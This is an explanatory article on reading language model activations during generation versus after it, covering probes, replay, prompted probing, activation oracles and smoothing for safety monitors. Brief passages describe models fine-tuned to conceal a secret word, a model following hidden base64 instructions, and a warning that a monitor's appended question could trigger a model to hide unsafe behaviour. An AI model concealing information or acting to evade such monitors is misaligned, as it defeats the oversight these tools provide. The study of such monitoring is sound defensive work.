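# Online and offline analysis of language model activations

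## How a language model writes and what a detector reads

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly computing which piece of text is likely to come next. Before producing each piece, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which carry information about properties of the text, such as whether it is harmful or whether an answer is correct. A detector that reads activations can work online, while the model is still writing, or offline, once the text is complete.

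The choice matters because chat services usually show a reply as it is generated. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) point out in *HaloGuard 2.0* that a classifier that waits for the full reply may flag harmful content only after it is on the user's screen. An online detector can intervene earlier, but it has to judge an unfinished reply. Some of what it lacks is later text, and some is only computation or time. Distinguishing the two requires understanding how a model generates text.

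### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a vector for each token and passes it through a stack of layers. Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model from Meta, has 80 layers.

Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward network then processes the vector at each position separately. Each part adds its result to the vector instead of overwriting it, so the vector accumulates contributions from every layer. This running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) made it central to its description of the transformer, the design behind most current language models. After the last layer, the model turns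 the vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

Strictly, an activation is the vector at one layer for one token position. We write it as $h_t^{(\ell)}$ for layer $\ell$ and position $t$, or $h_t$ when the layer does not matter.

### The causal mask

Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between positions, so it decides what an activation can contain. From the vector at each position the layer computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The match between one position's query and another position's key sets how much of the other position's value flows in. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, writes the general update as a sum over all positions. Models that generate text restrict that sum with a causal mask, which gives every later position a weight of zero:

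$$o_t = \sum_{j \le t} a_{tj}\, v_j, \qquad a_{tj} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $o_t$ is the output of attention at position $t$ and $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors. Before the first layer, the vector at position $t$ depends only on token $t$. At every layer, attention mixes in vectors only from positions up to $t$, and each of those depends only on tokens up to its own position. Every activation at position $t$ is therefore a function of tokens 1 to $t$, and later tokens cannot change it.

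### Reading a prompt and generating a reply

Keys and values at earlier positions never change, so the software that runs the model can compute them once and store them in a key-value cache. Otherwise, it would have to recompute them for the whole text at every new token. *SLIM* (2026) explains that the cache reduces the attention computation for a new token from a product of two matrices to a product of one query vector with the stored keys.

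The model fills the cache in two phases. All tokens of the user's prompt exist from the start, so the model processes them together in one parallel pass, the prefill. *InferScale* (2026) reports that the attention work in this pass is on the order of $n^2$ for a prompt of $n$ tokens. In the decode phase, the model then produces the reply one token at a time and adds one entry to the cache for each. Ordinary decoding can't run as a single parallel pass on any hardware, because each token is part of the input for the next.

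Prefill gives a detector the activations of the whole prompt at once, before the reply begins. The causal mask still applies, so the activation at the fifth prompt token contains nothing about the sixth, even though the same pass processes both. A detector can still combine the two activations because it has both vectors.

### One step of generation

Let $x_1, \dots, x_t$ be all the tokens so far, prompt included. One decode step then runs as follows.

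1. The model takes in $x_t$, the most recent token, together with the cache for positions 1 to $t-1$.
2. Layer by layer it computes the activations $h_t$ and adds the new keys and values to the cache.
3. From the top-layer vector it computes a distribution over the next token, $p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$.
4. The software draws $x_{t+1}$ from this distribution.
5. The software sends $x_{t+1}$ to the user and feeds it back in as the input of the next step, unless it is the end marker or the reply has reached its maximum length.

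A monitor can read $h_t$ after the second item and stop the reply before the user sees $x_{t+1}$. At that point, $x_{t+1}$ has not yet been drawn. If the distribution gives one token a probability of 0.6 and another 0.3, the activation reflects both possibilities, and the software then draws a token at random according to the distribution. Under greedy decoding, which *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) uses in its experiments, the software always takes the most probable token, so the distribution determines $x_{t+1}$. The tokens after it still take further steps to compute.

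Once the software has drawn $x_{t+1}$, anyone can read the token as text, but it has no activation until the model processes it in the next step. A service that displays every token immediately therefore shows $x_{t+1}$ before an activation monitor can judge that token itself. The service can avoid this by holding each token back for one step. The last token drawn before a length limit gets no activation during generation.

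Papers number these events differently, which matters when comparing delays of a few tokens. *PGuard* (2026), from a group at Alibaba, describes a detector that reads the generating model's own residual stream. It follows the convention above, using the state at position $t$ to judge the text up to and including $x_t$, while the same pass predicts $x_{t+1}$. In *AERIC* (2026), which also monitors the generator's hidden states, $h_t$ represents the text *before* the $t$-th reply token, so its index is one higher for the same state. A detector's score may also arrive too late even if the activation was available in time. PGuard's software delivers risk scores while decoding continues, and has an option to compute them only every few tokens.

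### A phrase that can go either way

A reply that contains the words "how to overdose" may go on to explain how families can prevent an overdose and where to find help, or it may go on to give harmful instructions. Streaming guardrails are safety classifiers that judge a response while it is being generated. In *FreoStream*, the source of the phrase, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) note that these guardrails may block the reply at the word "overdose" even when the text is about prevention. Their own guardrail is a separate model that reads text, not activations.

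Activations do not remove the ambiguity. If two replies to the same prompt are identical through the word "overdose" and then differ, the same model computes the same activations for both at every position through that word, because the causal mask hides later tokens. A detector that applies a fixed rule to only the text and activations up to that point must give both replies the same score there, however large or well trained it is, so it either stops both or lets both continue.

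The prompt is evidence of how the text will continue. Prevention advice is more likely after a request for a leaflet for worried parents than after a request for a lethal dose, and the activations at "overdose" can reflect that. But a model can still produce either continuation after either request. In a similar chemistry example from Lenin and colleagues, an opening about what one "would first need" to synthesise a compound may lead to a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure.

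### Probes, thresholds and error rates

The usual detector for activations is a probe, a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to read one property from a model's activations. A linear probe computes

$$s_t = \sigma(w \cdot h_t + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Training sets the weight vector $w$ and the offset $b$. The function $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and the probe flags position $t$ when $s_t$ reaches a threshold $\tau$. This takes very little computation compared with running the model itself. The default version of AERIC has three linear parts with a total of 387 trainable parameters. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) report that probes use six orders of magnitude less computation than monitors that are themselves medium-sized language models, because probes reuse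 vectors the generating model has already computed.

Two rates describe a probe at a given threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of examples with the property that the probe flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of examples without the property that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates or leaves them unchanged. The AUROC summarizes this trade-off across all thresholds as the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

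A probe can have a high AUROC but perform modestly at the threshold a service would need. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to find conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm. Their chosen design, which takes a learned weighted average over the tokens, had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on the development datasets. But at a 1% false positive rate, their best probe detected 43% of the high-stakes cases in the evaluation, while the best language-model monitor detected 55%. They conclude that such probes work better as a first filter than in a role where every false alarm reaches a user.

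The AUROC also doesn't measure how soon a monitor would raise an alarm. On DiaSafety, a test set of dialogues whose harm depends on context, AERIC reaches an AUROC of 0.7143 with the model Qwen3-8B. Although AERIC can run during generation, this figure uses the smoothed score at the end of each reply, so it measures only how well the monitor ranks replies.

False-positive rates also need a unit, such as per token or per transcript. A probe that wrongly flags 1% of harmless tokens will flag, on average, three tokens in a harmless 300-token reply. The rate per transcript depends on the aggregation rule, which turns many token scores into one decision. If a single flag stops the reply, that rate can be far above 1%.

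### Token labels and transcript-level labels

A token label records whether the behaviour appears at one position, while a transcript-level label records whether a whole exchange shows it, but not where. McKenzie and colleagues used transcript-level labels, which are much cheaper to obtain. In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe token-by-token annotation as prohibitively expensive, and also as subjective because a token's harmfulness often depends on distant context.

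A detector trained only on transcript-level labels can score every token, but those scores are less informative about individual tokens than they seem. *TRACE* (2026) learns from one label per response and accumulates risk over the activations of a reply. The paper warns that the point where the risk crosses the threshold does not establish the token at which harm begins.

Suppose we copy each reply's label onto all its tokens. In the overdose example, the word "overdose" is then labeled safe in the prevention reply and unsafe in the harmful one, although the activations at that word are identical. No probe can fit both labels. Under the usual training loss, the best output is the share of replies with that opening that are labeled unsafe in the training data, which is a prediction about the rest of the reply rather than an assessment of the text so far.

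Lenin and colleagues avoid this by marking the onset, the point at which the unsafe content begins. Tokens before the onset count as safe and the rest as unsafe, so a reply that opens with a refusal and then supplies a procedure turns unsafe only at the procedure. Position labels may add little if nearly all harmful examples are unsafe from the first token, as were 141,599 of the 144,721 unsafe responses in their first corpus. A guard can do well on such data by judging the prompt and ignoring the reply. On matched pairs, in which one prompt has both a safe and an unsafe answer, a guard with conventional training data handled only 13.9% of pairs correctly. HaloGuard reads text, but a probe could learn the same shortcut, since activations early in a reply carry information about the prompt.

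When no one has marked where unsafe content begins, developers estimate it. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one method, also for a guard that reads text. A model continues a response from successive prefixes, and the method checks whether the continuations are unsafe. A harmless prefix can have many unsafe continuations, so a second language model also judges whether the content is unsafe at that point. The method sets the boundary at the first token where both tests indicate unsafe content. PGuard takes a middle course by labeling segments and using each label to supervise selected positions near the end of its segment.

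### What "online" and "offline" mean

An online monitor is a detector whose output at token $t$ depends only on tokens and activations up to $t$. Offline analysis runs after the sequence has ended and can use every position to judge any other. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) includes an example of online monitoring. At checkpoints while a model solves a math problem, probes average the activations of all tokens generated so far and predict whether the final answer will be correct.

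Whether a monitor is online depends on what text each score uses, not on when the score is computed. The PGuard experiments include a replay of recorded risk scores to find where the detector would first have fired. Although the replay happens after the fact, it measures an online monitor because each score uses only the text up to its own position. The definition also sets no limit on computation. AERIC separately requires its monitor to be "same-pass", meaning that it may not run the generating model an extra time. A monitor that broke this rule and spent a minute on every prefix would be slow and use a lot of computation, but it would still be online.

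"Online" and "offline" have other meanings in related work. In machine learning, online learning means updating a model's parameters as new examples arrive. A probe trained earlier on finished transcripts, with its weights now fixed, does no online learning, but it is still an online monitor if it scores a reply token by token. Fang and colleagues use the words in a way close to the monitoring sense. They call selecting useful features before deployment "offline" and tracking those features during generation "online".

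Engineers also call a check online if it runs before a reply or an action takes effect, and offline if it runs afterwards. This differs from the distinction based on what information the analysis uses. For example, a service can hold back a whole reply and analyse it with every token available before releasing it. That check is online in the engineers' sense but offline in the sense of information, and the user loses the benefit of streaming. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) buffers one sentence at a time. Its guard, which reads text, judges everything up to the end of a sentence while the model is already writing the next one out of the user's sight. Later tokens may therefore exist when the guard makes its judgement, but it does not use them.

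EleutherAI, a research group, uses "online" and "offline" in yet another way in a study of anomaly detection. The group fine-tuned Mistral 7B to answer correctly when the prompt contained one kind of name and to follow an unreliable heuristic when it contained another, then tried to distinguish the two modes using the model's internals. Its online detectors learned only from trusted examples and scored each test example without further data. Its offline detectors also had the test set, with its examples labelled as test examples but not as normal or anomalous. The best average AUROC was 0.87 online and 0.94 offline, with a different scoring method in each case. The offline detectors' additional evidence came from other test examples, not from later tokens in the sequence being scored.

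## What a finished transcript adds to the same activations

Offline analysis of a finished reply starts from the same activations that an online monitor could read while the model was writing. The causal mask ensures this in principle, though the way a service runs the model can introduce differences. Any advantage of offline analysis therefore comes from later positions in the text or from more computation. An online monitor has no access to later positions, but with enough time and hardware it could do the extra computation on the text written so far.

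### Why later tokens leave earlier activations unchanged

With a causal mask, the activation $h_t^{(\ell)}$ depends only on the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_t$. An induction over the layers confirms this claim for the whole model, including the feed-forward networks. It holds before the first layer. Suppose it holds at layer $\ell$. The next layer computes

$$u_t = h_t^{(\ell)} + \text{Attn}\big(h_1^{(\ell)}, \dots, h_t^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad h_t^{(\ell+1)} = u_t + \text{FFN}(u_t)$$

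Attention uses only vectors for which the claim already holds, and the feed-forward network uses only $u_t$. Models also rescale vectors between these steps, but separately at each position. The claim therefore holds at layer $\ell+1$ and, by induction, at every layer.

An analyst can recover the activations later by running the model over the finished transcript in one parallel pass, a procedure known as teacher forcing. This gives the same activation at each position as generation did. A probe that scored the word "overdose" 0.4 during generation will score it 0.4 again in the replay, regardless of what came after it in the reply.

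The replay needs the same weights and the same tokens, including any hidden system prompt. Saved text may not be enough to recover the tokens, because a model can write "overdose" as two tokens, "over" and "dose", while the software that splits the saved text might produce one. Services that plan to replay transcripts should store the token IDs.

### When a replay gives different activations

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change a sum. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds back to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding 4 + 4 first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010.

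Generation with a key-value cache adds terms in a different order from a computation without one. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) reports that the two can produce different tokens in 16-bit arithmetic (FP16). In 32-bit arithmetic, the divergence shrank by eight orders of magnitude and no tokens changed. Each run in that experiment continued from its own tokens. A replay keeps the tokens fixed, so a rounding error can't change the text, but it can still move a probe score across a nearby threshold.

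Regenerating a reply is less reliable than replaying it. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compares two 16-bit formats and describes prompts whose activations are effectively identical in both but whose outputs still diverge. The divergence comes from the last calculation, where two candidate tokens are nearly tied. Redoing that calculation in 32-bit arithmetic, a fix that applied to 30 of 100 prompts, made the outputs match for 22 of those 30.

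Server load also matters because software processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order of additions. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis from Thinking Machines Lab that identifies varying load as the main reason nearly all model services give inconsistent outputs. An analyst can separate such effects from a real influence of later text by replaying one prefix with two different continuations of equal length. The prefix activations should agree as closely as those from two runs on identical text.

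Missing context can cause larger differences than rounding. Some services drop the oldest messages of a long conversation, replace them with a summary, or delete cache entries to save memory. A replay of the full transcript then gives the model text that it no longer had when it wrote the reply. To match the online activations, the replay has to make the same changes at the same points.

Mixture-of-experts models can break an assumption of the proof. Their layers contain several feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. If the router uses only the token's own vector, the proof still works. But some implementations limit how many tokens from a batch each expert processes, or assign each expert its highest-scoring tokens. A token's activation then depends on the other tokens in the batch. In a parallel replay, these include later tokens of the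 same transcript, which can displace an earlier token from an expert. Recording the routing during generation and reusing it in the replay avoids this.

In models with bidirectional attention, later text can change the activations at earlier positions. BERT, an older model that researchers use to classify text, has no causal mask, so each position takes in the words on both sides. Its activation at "overdose" can change when the next sentence is about prevention. An online monitor that uses BERT as a separate reader has to run it again on each longer prefix, and the activations at all earlier positions may change each time.

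### Separating later evidence from extra computation

In the ordinary causal case, the sources of an offline advantage divide as follows.

| Offline analysis can use | Can an online monitor use it at token $t$? | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens after $t$ and their activations | No | They do not exist yet |
| A second reading of the text | Yes, of the prefix | Another pass through the model at every check |
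| Activations from all layers | Yes, up to $t$ | Memory and data transfer |
| A larger classifier | Yes, on the prefix | Computing cost and delay |
| Human review | Yes, if generation pauses | Minutes of waiting, and wages |

The two replies that are identical up to "overdose" show why the first row differs from the others. At that word, a larger classifier or a human reviewer might estimate the chance of a harmful continuation better than a small probe does, but neither could distinguish the two replies.

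Comparing a small online probe with a large offline classifier mixes the two kinds of advantage. Running the large classifier on the prefix as well separates them. Let $A(m, x_{1:t})$ be the performance of method $m$ when it has the first $t$ tokens of an $n$-token transcript. Then

$$\begin{aligned} A(\text{large}, x_{1:n}) - A(\text{small}, x_{1:t}) ={}& \big[A(\text{large}, x_{1:n}) - A(\text{large}, x_{1:t})\big] \\ &+ \big[A(\text{large}, x_{1:t}) - A(\text{small}, x_{1:t})\big] \end{aligned}$$

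The large classifier's improvement from partial to whole transcripts measures the benefit of later text, and its advantage over the small probe on the same partial transcripts measures the benefit of the larger method. Suppose the small probe has an AUROC of 0.80 on the first 50 tokens, and the large classifier has 0.86 on the same tokens and 0.95 on whole transcripts. Later text then accounts for 0.09 of the total gain of 0.15, and the larger method for 0.06. The comparison is fair only if the large classifier was also trained on partial transcripts. A classifier trained only on complete replies may do badly on fragments because it hasn't seen any, which would make later text look more valuable than it is.

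### Repeating the text

A causal model can't revise the activation at an early word, but it can compute a new one. If the input contains the same text twice, every token of the second copy can attend to the whole first copy. For a text of $n$ tokens, the activation at token $i$ of the second copy is

$$h'_i = f(x_1, \dots, x_n, x_1, \dots, x_i)$$

In the first copy of the transcript, the activation at token $x_i$ depends only on $x_1, \dots, x_i$. The second copy comes after the complete reply, so its activation at "overdose" can reflect whether the reply gave prevention advice or harmful instructions. This is one way to use later evidence to judge an earlier token, which statisticians call smoothing.

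Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026), in *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, used repetition to study how the length of each token's vector relates to its direction. Their measure compares a token with all others in the text, which makes little sense if the token's activation contains nothing about the tokens after it. They first tried comparing each token only with earlier ones, but tokens near the start then had too few neighbours. So they repeated each of 100 paragraphs in the input to GPT-2 and three newer causal models, and analysed only the second copy. BERT needed no repetition. They did not test whether repetition helps a detector.

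An online monitor can repeat the prefix too, but the second copy then reflects only the text written so far, and repeated checks take more computation. Rereading a 300-token reply once at the end means processing 300 extra tokens. Rereading the whole prefix after every token would raise this to $1 + 2 + \dots + 300 = 45{,}150$, while rereading it every 30 tokens would require 1,650. A service would also have to train its probe on second-copy activations, since these may differ systematically from the ones the model computes while writing.

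### Appending a question

Prompted probing adds a question after the text and applies a probe to the activations that follow the question. Tillman and Mossing, two OpenAI researchers, tested this on a version of GPT-4o in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (2025). They put a passage into a user message, asked a question such as whether it contained violence, and requested a "Yes" or "No". They then applied a linear probe to the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote an answer.

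The new positions can combine information from the whole passage for this specific question. Lee gives a similar explanation for blank "pause" tokens, which other researchers added to the input to let the model compute more before answering. These tokens worked better at the end of the input than at the start. At the end, they give the model more positions from which to attend to the final tokens.

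Tillman and Mossing compared two templates. One asked the question both before and after the passage, and the other only after it. With the question in front, the activations over the passage can depend on the question, so each question requires a separate pass over the passage. With the question only at the end, the causal mask keeps those activations the same for every question. The model can process the passage once and then only the short endings. For $N$ questions, the costs beyond generation are roughly

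$$\text{question before and after: } N\, C_{\text{passage}}, \qquad \text{question after: } C_{\text{passage}} + N\, C_{\text{question}}$$

For ten questions of 40 tokens each about a 1,000-token passage, the more efficient template processes about 1,400 tokens and the other more than 10,000. The researchers used the more efficient one for their main results because it was almost as accurate as the other. It still requires a new pass over the passage, because it rewrites the conversation as plain text inside a new message. Appending the question to the original conversation could reuse the existing cache.

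The experiments covered harassment and violence in 2,610 expert-labelled passages, sentiment in about 10,000 film reviews, and factual errors in GPT-4o's answers to difficult questions. The test set for factual errors contained 1,013 positive and 1,017 negative examples, but the one for harassment contained only 149 positive and 373 negative. Activations from about three quarters of the way through the model worked best.

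Prompted probes outperformed ordinary probes on the last token, most clearly with few training examples. With enough examples, both could beat the simpler baseline of comparing the model's own probabilities for "Yes" and "No". All the probing methods were much better than this baseline at finding factual errors. Combining the probe with the model's answer was not substantially better than using the better of the two alone.

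Another method performed nearly as well when there was plenty of training data, without any further passes through GPT-4o. It used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents each activation with a small number of active features, and took each feature's highest value over all tokens. An online monitor can update these maximums as the text grows. Because the results were close, Tillman and Mossing suggest that asking the question may mostly gather information already present in activations across the passage.

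The study did not compare these methods with fine-tuning GPT-4o for the task, and the researchers mention informally that a much smaller fine-tuned moderation model did as well or slightly better on harassment and violence. They also warn that if the monitor shares weights with the model it checks, the appended question could trigger the model to hide unsafe behaviour. An ordinary probe reads the original activations without adding a question that could have this effect.

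### Passing activations to another model

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built such models in *Activation Oracles*.

1. The model under study processes a text, and software stores $K$ activation vectors $v_1, \dots, v_K$ from one layer.
2. The oracle receives a prompt with the layer number, $K$ placeholder tokens and a question, such as whether the text is positive.
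3. After the oracle's second layer, software adds each stored vector to the oracle's own vector $h_i$ at the matching placeholder:
$$h'_i = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$
4. The oracle writes its answer in words.

The formula gives every added vector the same length as $h_i$, so the oracle can accept activations from different layers without adjustment. Training used about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a system prompt, yes-or-no classifications, and predictions of up to 20 tokens before or after the stored activations. For Qwen3-8B, training took ten hours on one H100 graphics processor.

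Their main tests used models that concealed information. In a game called Taboo, 20 fine-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B each gave hints about a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method based on model internals. Another model followed instructions hidden in its prompt in base64, a reversible text encoding. Here the oracle scored 59% against 52%. The researchers also fine-tuned models on facts about invented people and gave the oracle activations from a sentence containing only a person's name. It answered about 14% of questions correctly for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles often guessed wrong and did not express uncertainty.

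The oracle may also reach a correct answer more simply, by reconstructing the words near the stored activations and answering from those, which critics call text inversion. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested for this in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*. They gave Qwen3-32B complete problems and versions that lacked necessary information, then inserted the same neutral phrases into its reasoning on both. Because the earlier text differed, the activations at the phrase could differ too. In 53 of 54 cases, the oracle gave the same verdict on whether information was missing. In a small test of whether the model was following a user's stated preference, the oracle reached an AUROC of 0.60 on the full response. A probe reached 0.77, but on its own training examples.

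Some weak results reflect how researchers read the oracle's answers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) found that oracles based on Qwen tended to answer "No" to any question. On one test for deference to the user, this gave an accuracy of 0.50, no better than guessing, but the difference between the oracle's scores for "Yes" and "No" still gave an AUROC of 0.83. The team used better training data, activations from five layers and stronger injection to raise the chance-corrected score on their own benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435. The new oracle still often invented details, and in many settings a person could learn the same things from the model's written reasoning.

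They also asked the original oracle why a model was about to reverse its reasoning. Its answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when it was given only the final activation, and 2.10 when it was given the last 50. All 50 came from before the reversal, so an online monitor could have used them too.

More computation can also show which answers to trust. When Bauer and colleagues drew ten answers to each Taboo question and kept an answer only if at least 80% of the ten agreed, precision rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but the oracle then answered only 19.4% of the questions. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) found that agreement among twenty answers gave the best-calibrated confidence for free-text replies. Asking the oracle to state its confidence as a number gave no useful signal. Generating twenty answers per check is practical after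 a conversation ends, but hard to do between two tokens.

### The data-processing limit

No amount of processing can extract information from activations that was not in their inputs. Let $E$ be a fact about the outside world, such as whether the person asking about overdoses is really a parent. Let $X$ be the prefix, $\theta$ the model's weights, and $H$ all the activations over the prefix. Apart from rounding, $X$ and $\theta$ determine $H$ completely. The data-processing inequality then gives

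$$I(E; H) \le I(E; X, \theta)$$

Here $I(A;B)$ is the mutual information, the average amount by which knowing $B$ reduces uncertainty about $A$. The inequality holds because the prefix and the weights determine $H$, so $H$ adds no information beyond them. A probe may indicate that the user is probably a parent, based on the wording and on patterns the model learned in training, but it can't confirm this.

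The weights are an essential part of this limit. In the Taboo experiment, the secret word was in the fine-tuned weights and appeared nowhere in the prompt, so someone reading only the prompt had little evidence of what it was. The activations made the word partly accessible. The base64 instructions, by contrast, were in the prompt, and anyone could decode them. Activations can help there because the model has already done some of the decoding, so a small probe may detect something it could not find in the raw characters.

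Activations can also lose information. Lee describes long sequences that differ only in their last token but have almost identical final activations. A detector that reads only the final activation may miss this difference, even though it is plain in the text.

Later tokens can add information that neither the prefix nor the weights contain. A user's next message may reveal what they want, and a search result may show that an earlier claim was false. The model's own later words also add information when the software samples tokens at random, because they show which continuation was sampled. Under greedy decoding, the prefix and weights determine the rest of the reply until new outside input arrives, so a monitor could in principle compute it by running the model ahead. With random sampling, running the model ahead produces possible continuations, which may not include the actual reply.

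## Judging the current token and reinterpreting earlier ones

Later tokens leave earlier activations unchanged, but they can change what a correct analysis concludes about an earlier point in the text. Let $Z_t$ be a property of the text at token $t$ that no one observes directly, such as whether the reply has turned harmful, and let $x_{1:t}$ be the evidence up to that token. Statisticians distinguish three estimates by the evidence each one uses:

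$$\text{filtering: } P(Z_t \mid x_{1:t}) \qquad \text{smoothing: } P(Z_t \mid x_{1:T}) \qquad \text{prediction: } P(Z_{t+k} \mid x_{1:t})$$

Here $T$ is the last token of the finished text. Filtering estimates the current state from the evidence so far, smoothing estimates an earlier state using later evidence as well, and prediction estimates the state $k$ tokens ahead. An online monitor can filter and predict, but it can smooth only if it waits for later tokens.

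### The forward and backward passes

A hidden Markov model is the simplest setting in which to calculate these estimates. Its hidden state changes from one step to the next with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. Each step also produces an observation whose probability depends only on the state. Suppose state 0 is harmless and state 1 is harmful. Let $A_{ij}$ be the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$, and $f_j(x)$ the probability of observing $x$ in state $j$. The filtered probability $\alpha_t(j) = P(Z_t = j \mid x_{1:t})$ then follows from the previous one:

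$$\alpha_t(j) \propto f_j(x_t) \sum_{i=0}^{1} A_{ij}\, \alpha_{t-1}(i)$$

The sum moves the old estimate forward by one token, and the factor $f_j(x_t)$ adjusts it for the new observation. The symbol $\propto$ means that the two results must still be divided by their total so that they add up to 1. A monitor that uses this recursion has to store only its latest estimate.

Smoothing adds a second pass that starts at the end. Let $\beta_t(i)$ be the probability of everything observed after token $t$ if the state at $t$ was $i$. At the last token nothing comes after, so $\beta_T(i) = 1$. For earlier tokens,

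$$\beta_t(i) = \sum_{j=0}^{1} A_{ij}\, f_j(x_{t+1})\, \beta_{t+1}(j), \qquad P(Z_t = i \mid x_{1:T}) \propto \alpha_t(i)\, \beta_t(i)$$

The smoothed estimate is therefore the filtered one, reweighted by how well each state explains the later observations.

### An example with four tokens

Suppose harm starts with probability 0.05 at each token and then persists to the end of the reply. A noisy signal fires with probability 0.8 on harmful tokens and 0.2 on harmless ones. Over four tokens, the signal is 0, 1, 1, 1, where 1 means it fired.

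After the first token, which gave no signal, the probability of harm is about 0.013. Harm might also start at the second token, so before its signal the probability is $0.013 + 0.05 \times 0.987 = 0.062$. The signal then fires, and the forward recursion gives

$$P(Z_2 = 1 \mid x_{1:2}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.062}{0.8 \times 0.062 + 0.2 \times 0.938} \approx 0.21$$

The third signal changes this estimate for token 2. If token 2 was harmful, the third signal had a 0.8 probability of firing. If token 2 was harmless, that probability was $0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.2 = 0.23$, because harm might have started at token 3. Reweighting 0.21 and 0.79 by these two probabilities raises the estimate for token 2 to 0.48. The fourth signal raises it to 0.69.

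| Token | Signal | Filtered probability of harm | Smoothed, after all four signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Both numbers for token 2 are correct. Of all texts whose first two signals are 0 and 1, 21% are harmful at the second token. The share rises to 69% among those where the next two signals also fire. An online monitor's score of 0.21 for token 2 is therefore correct, even if a reviewer with the whole text later marks that token as harmful.

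Later evidence can also lower the estimate. If the third and fourth signals had been 0, the probability for token 2 would have fallen to 0.02. The filtered estimate equals the average of the smoothed estimates over all possible continuations, weighted by how likely each one is. So if a monitor's scores for earlier tokens tend to rise once more text is available, its online scores were too low.

Smoothing does not always lead to certainty either. Even if the signal kept firing forever, the probability for token 2 would never exceed about 0.80, because a long run of firings shows that harm began early but gives little evidence of whether it began at the second token or the third.

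These calculations assume that the signals are independent once the state is known. A probe's scores on neighbouring tokens are unlikely to meet this assumption, because the activations are computed from much of the same text. A single word such as "overdose" might make a probe fire on that word and on the two tokens after it. If the firings at tokens 3 and 4 only repeat the one at token 2, they add no evidence, and the probability of harm at token 4 is 0.29 instead of 0.85.

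### Waiting for a few more tokens

Fixed-lag smoothing lies between filtering and full smoothing. The monitor judges token $t$ when $k$ more tokens have arrived:

$$P(Z_t \mid x_{1:t+k})$$

With $k = 0$ this is filtering. For larger $k$, a service can hold back the last $k$ tokens, so that it has $k$ tokens of later evidence about each token before the user sees it. This delays the start of the reply. At 50 tokens per second, a buffer of 20 tokens delays the first word by 0.4 seconds, after which the text appears at its usual speed.

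In the example, if the signal keeps firing, the estimate for token 2 is 0.21 with no lag, then 0.48, 0.69, 0.77 and 0.80 with lags of one to four tokens. Most of the improvement comes from the first two tokens of lag. How quickly the gains shrink depends on the process. Clearer signals reveal the state sooner, and weak ones may need a long buffer.

A buffer helps even if the monitor only filters. Suppose the service stops a reply when the filtered probability of harm reaches 0.5. It stops at token 3, where the estimate is 0.57. If the service holds back each token only until it has been judged, the user has already seen tokens 1 and 2. With a buffer of two more tokens, the user has seen none of the reply, because the service doesn't release token 1 until it has judged token 3.

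Smoothing would not have made the monitor stop sooner. In this model harm never ends, so the latest token is always at least as likely to be harmful as any earlier one. Smoothing does help decide how much of the withheld text to delete. After all four signals, the probability that harm began at token 2 is 0.55. It is 0.14 for token 1, 0.13 for token 3 and 0.03 for token 4, with a 0.15 chance that harm has not begun at all. A service that wants to keep the harmless opening would most plausibly cut before token 2. If harm could also end, smoothing could find a harmful passage in the middle of a reply whose current text is harmless.

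### Evidence about the past and changes of meaning

In the overdose example, a service might hold back the phrase "how to overdose" until the model has generated ten more tokens. If those tokens are about recognising symptoms and calling an ambulance, the service has better grounds for releasing the phrase than it had when the phrase first appeared. The buffer is less useful if the reply opens with general remarks and reaches the instructions only after the tenth token.

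Later words can bear on an earlier phrase in two ways. First, they can reveal something that was already true. Suppose a user who claimed to be a worried parent writes in the next message that they want to hurt someone. If they already wanted this when the model wrote "overdose", the message is evidence about a state that existed then. Estimating that state afterwards is smoothing in the strict sense. Similarly, in the hidden Markov model, token 2 was either harmful or harmless all along, and only the estimate changed, from 0.21 to 0.69.

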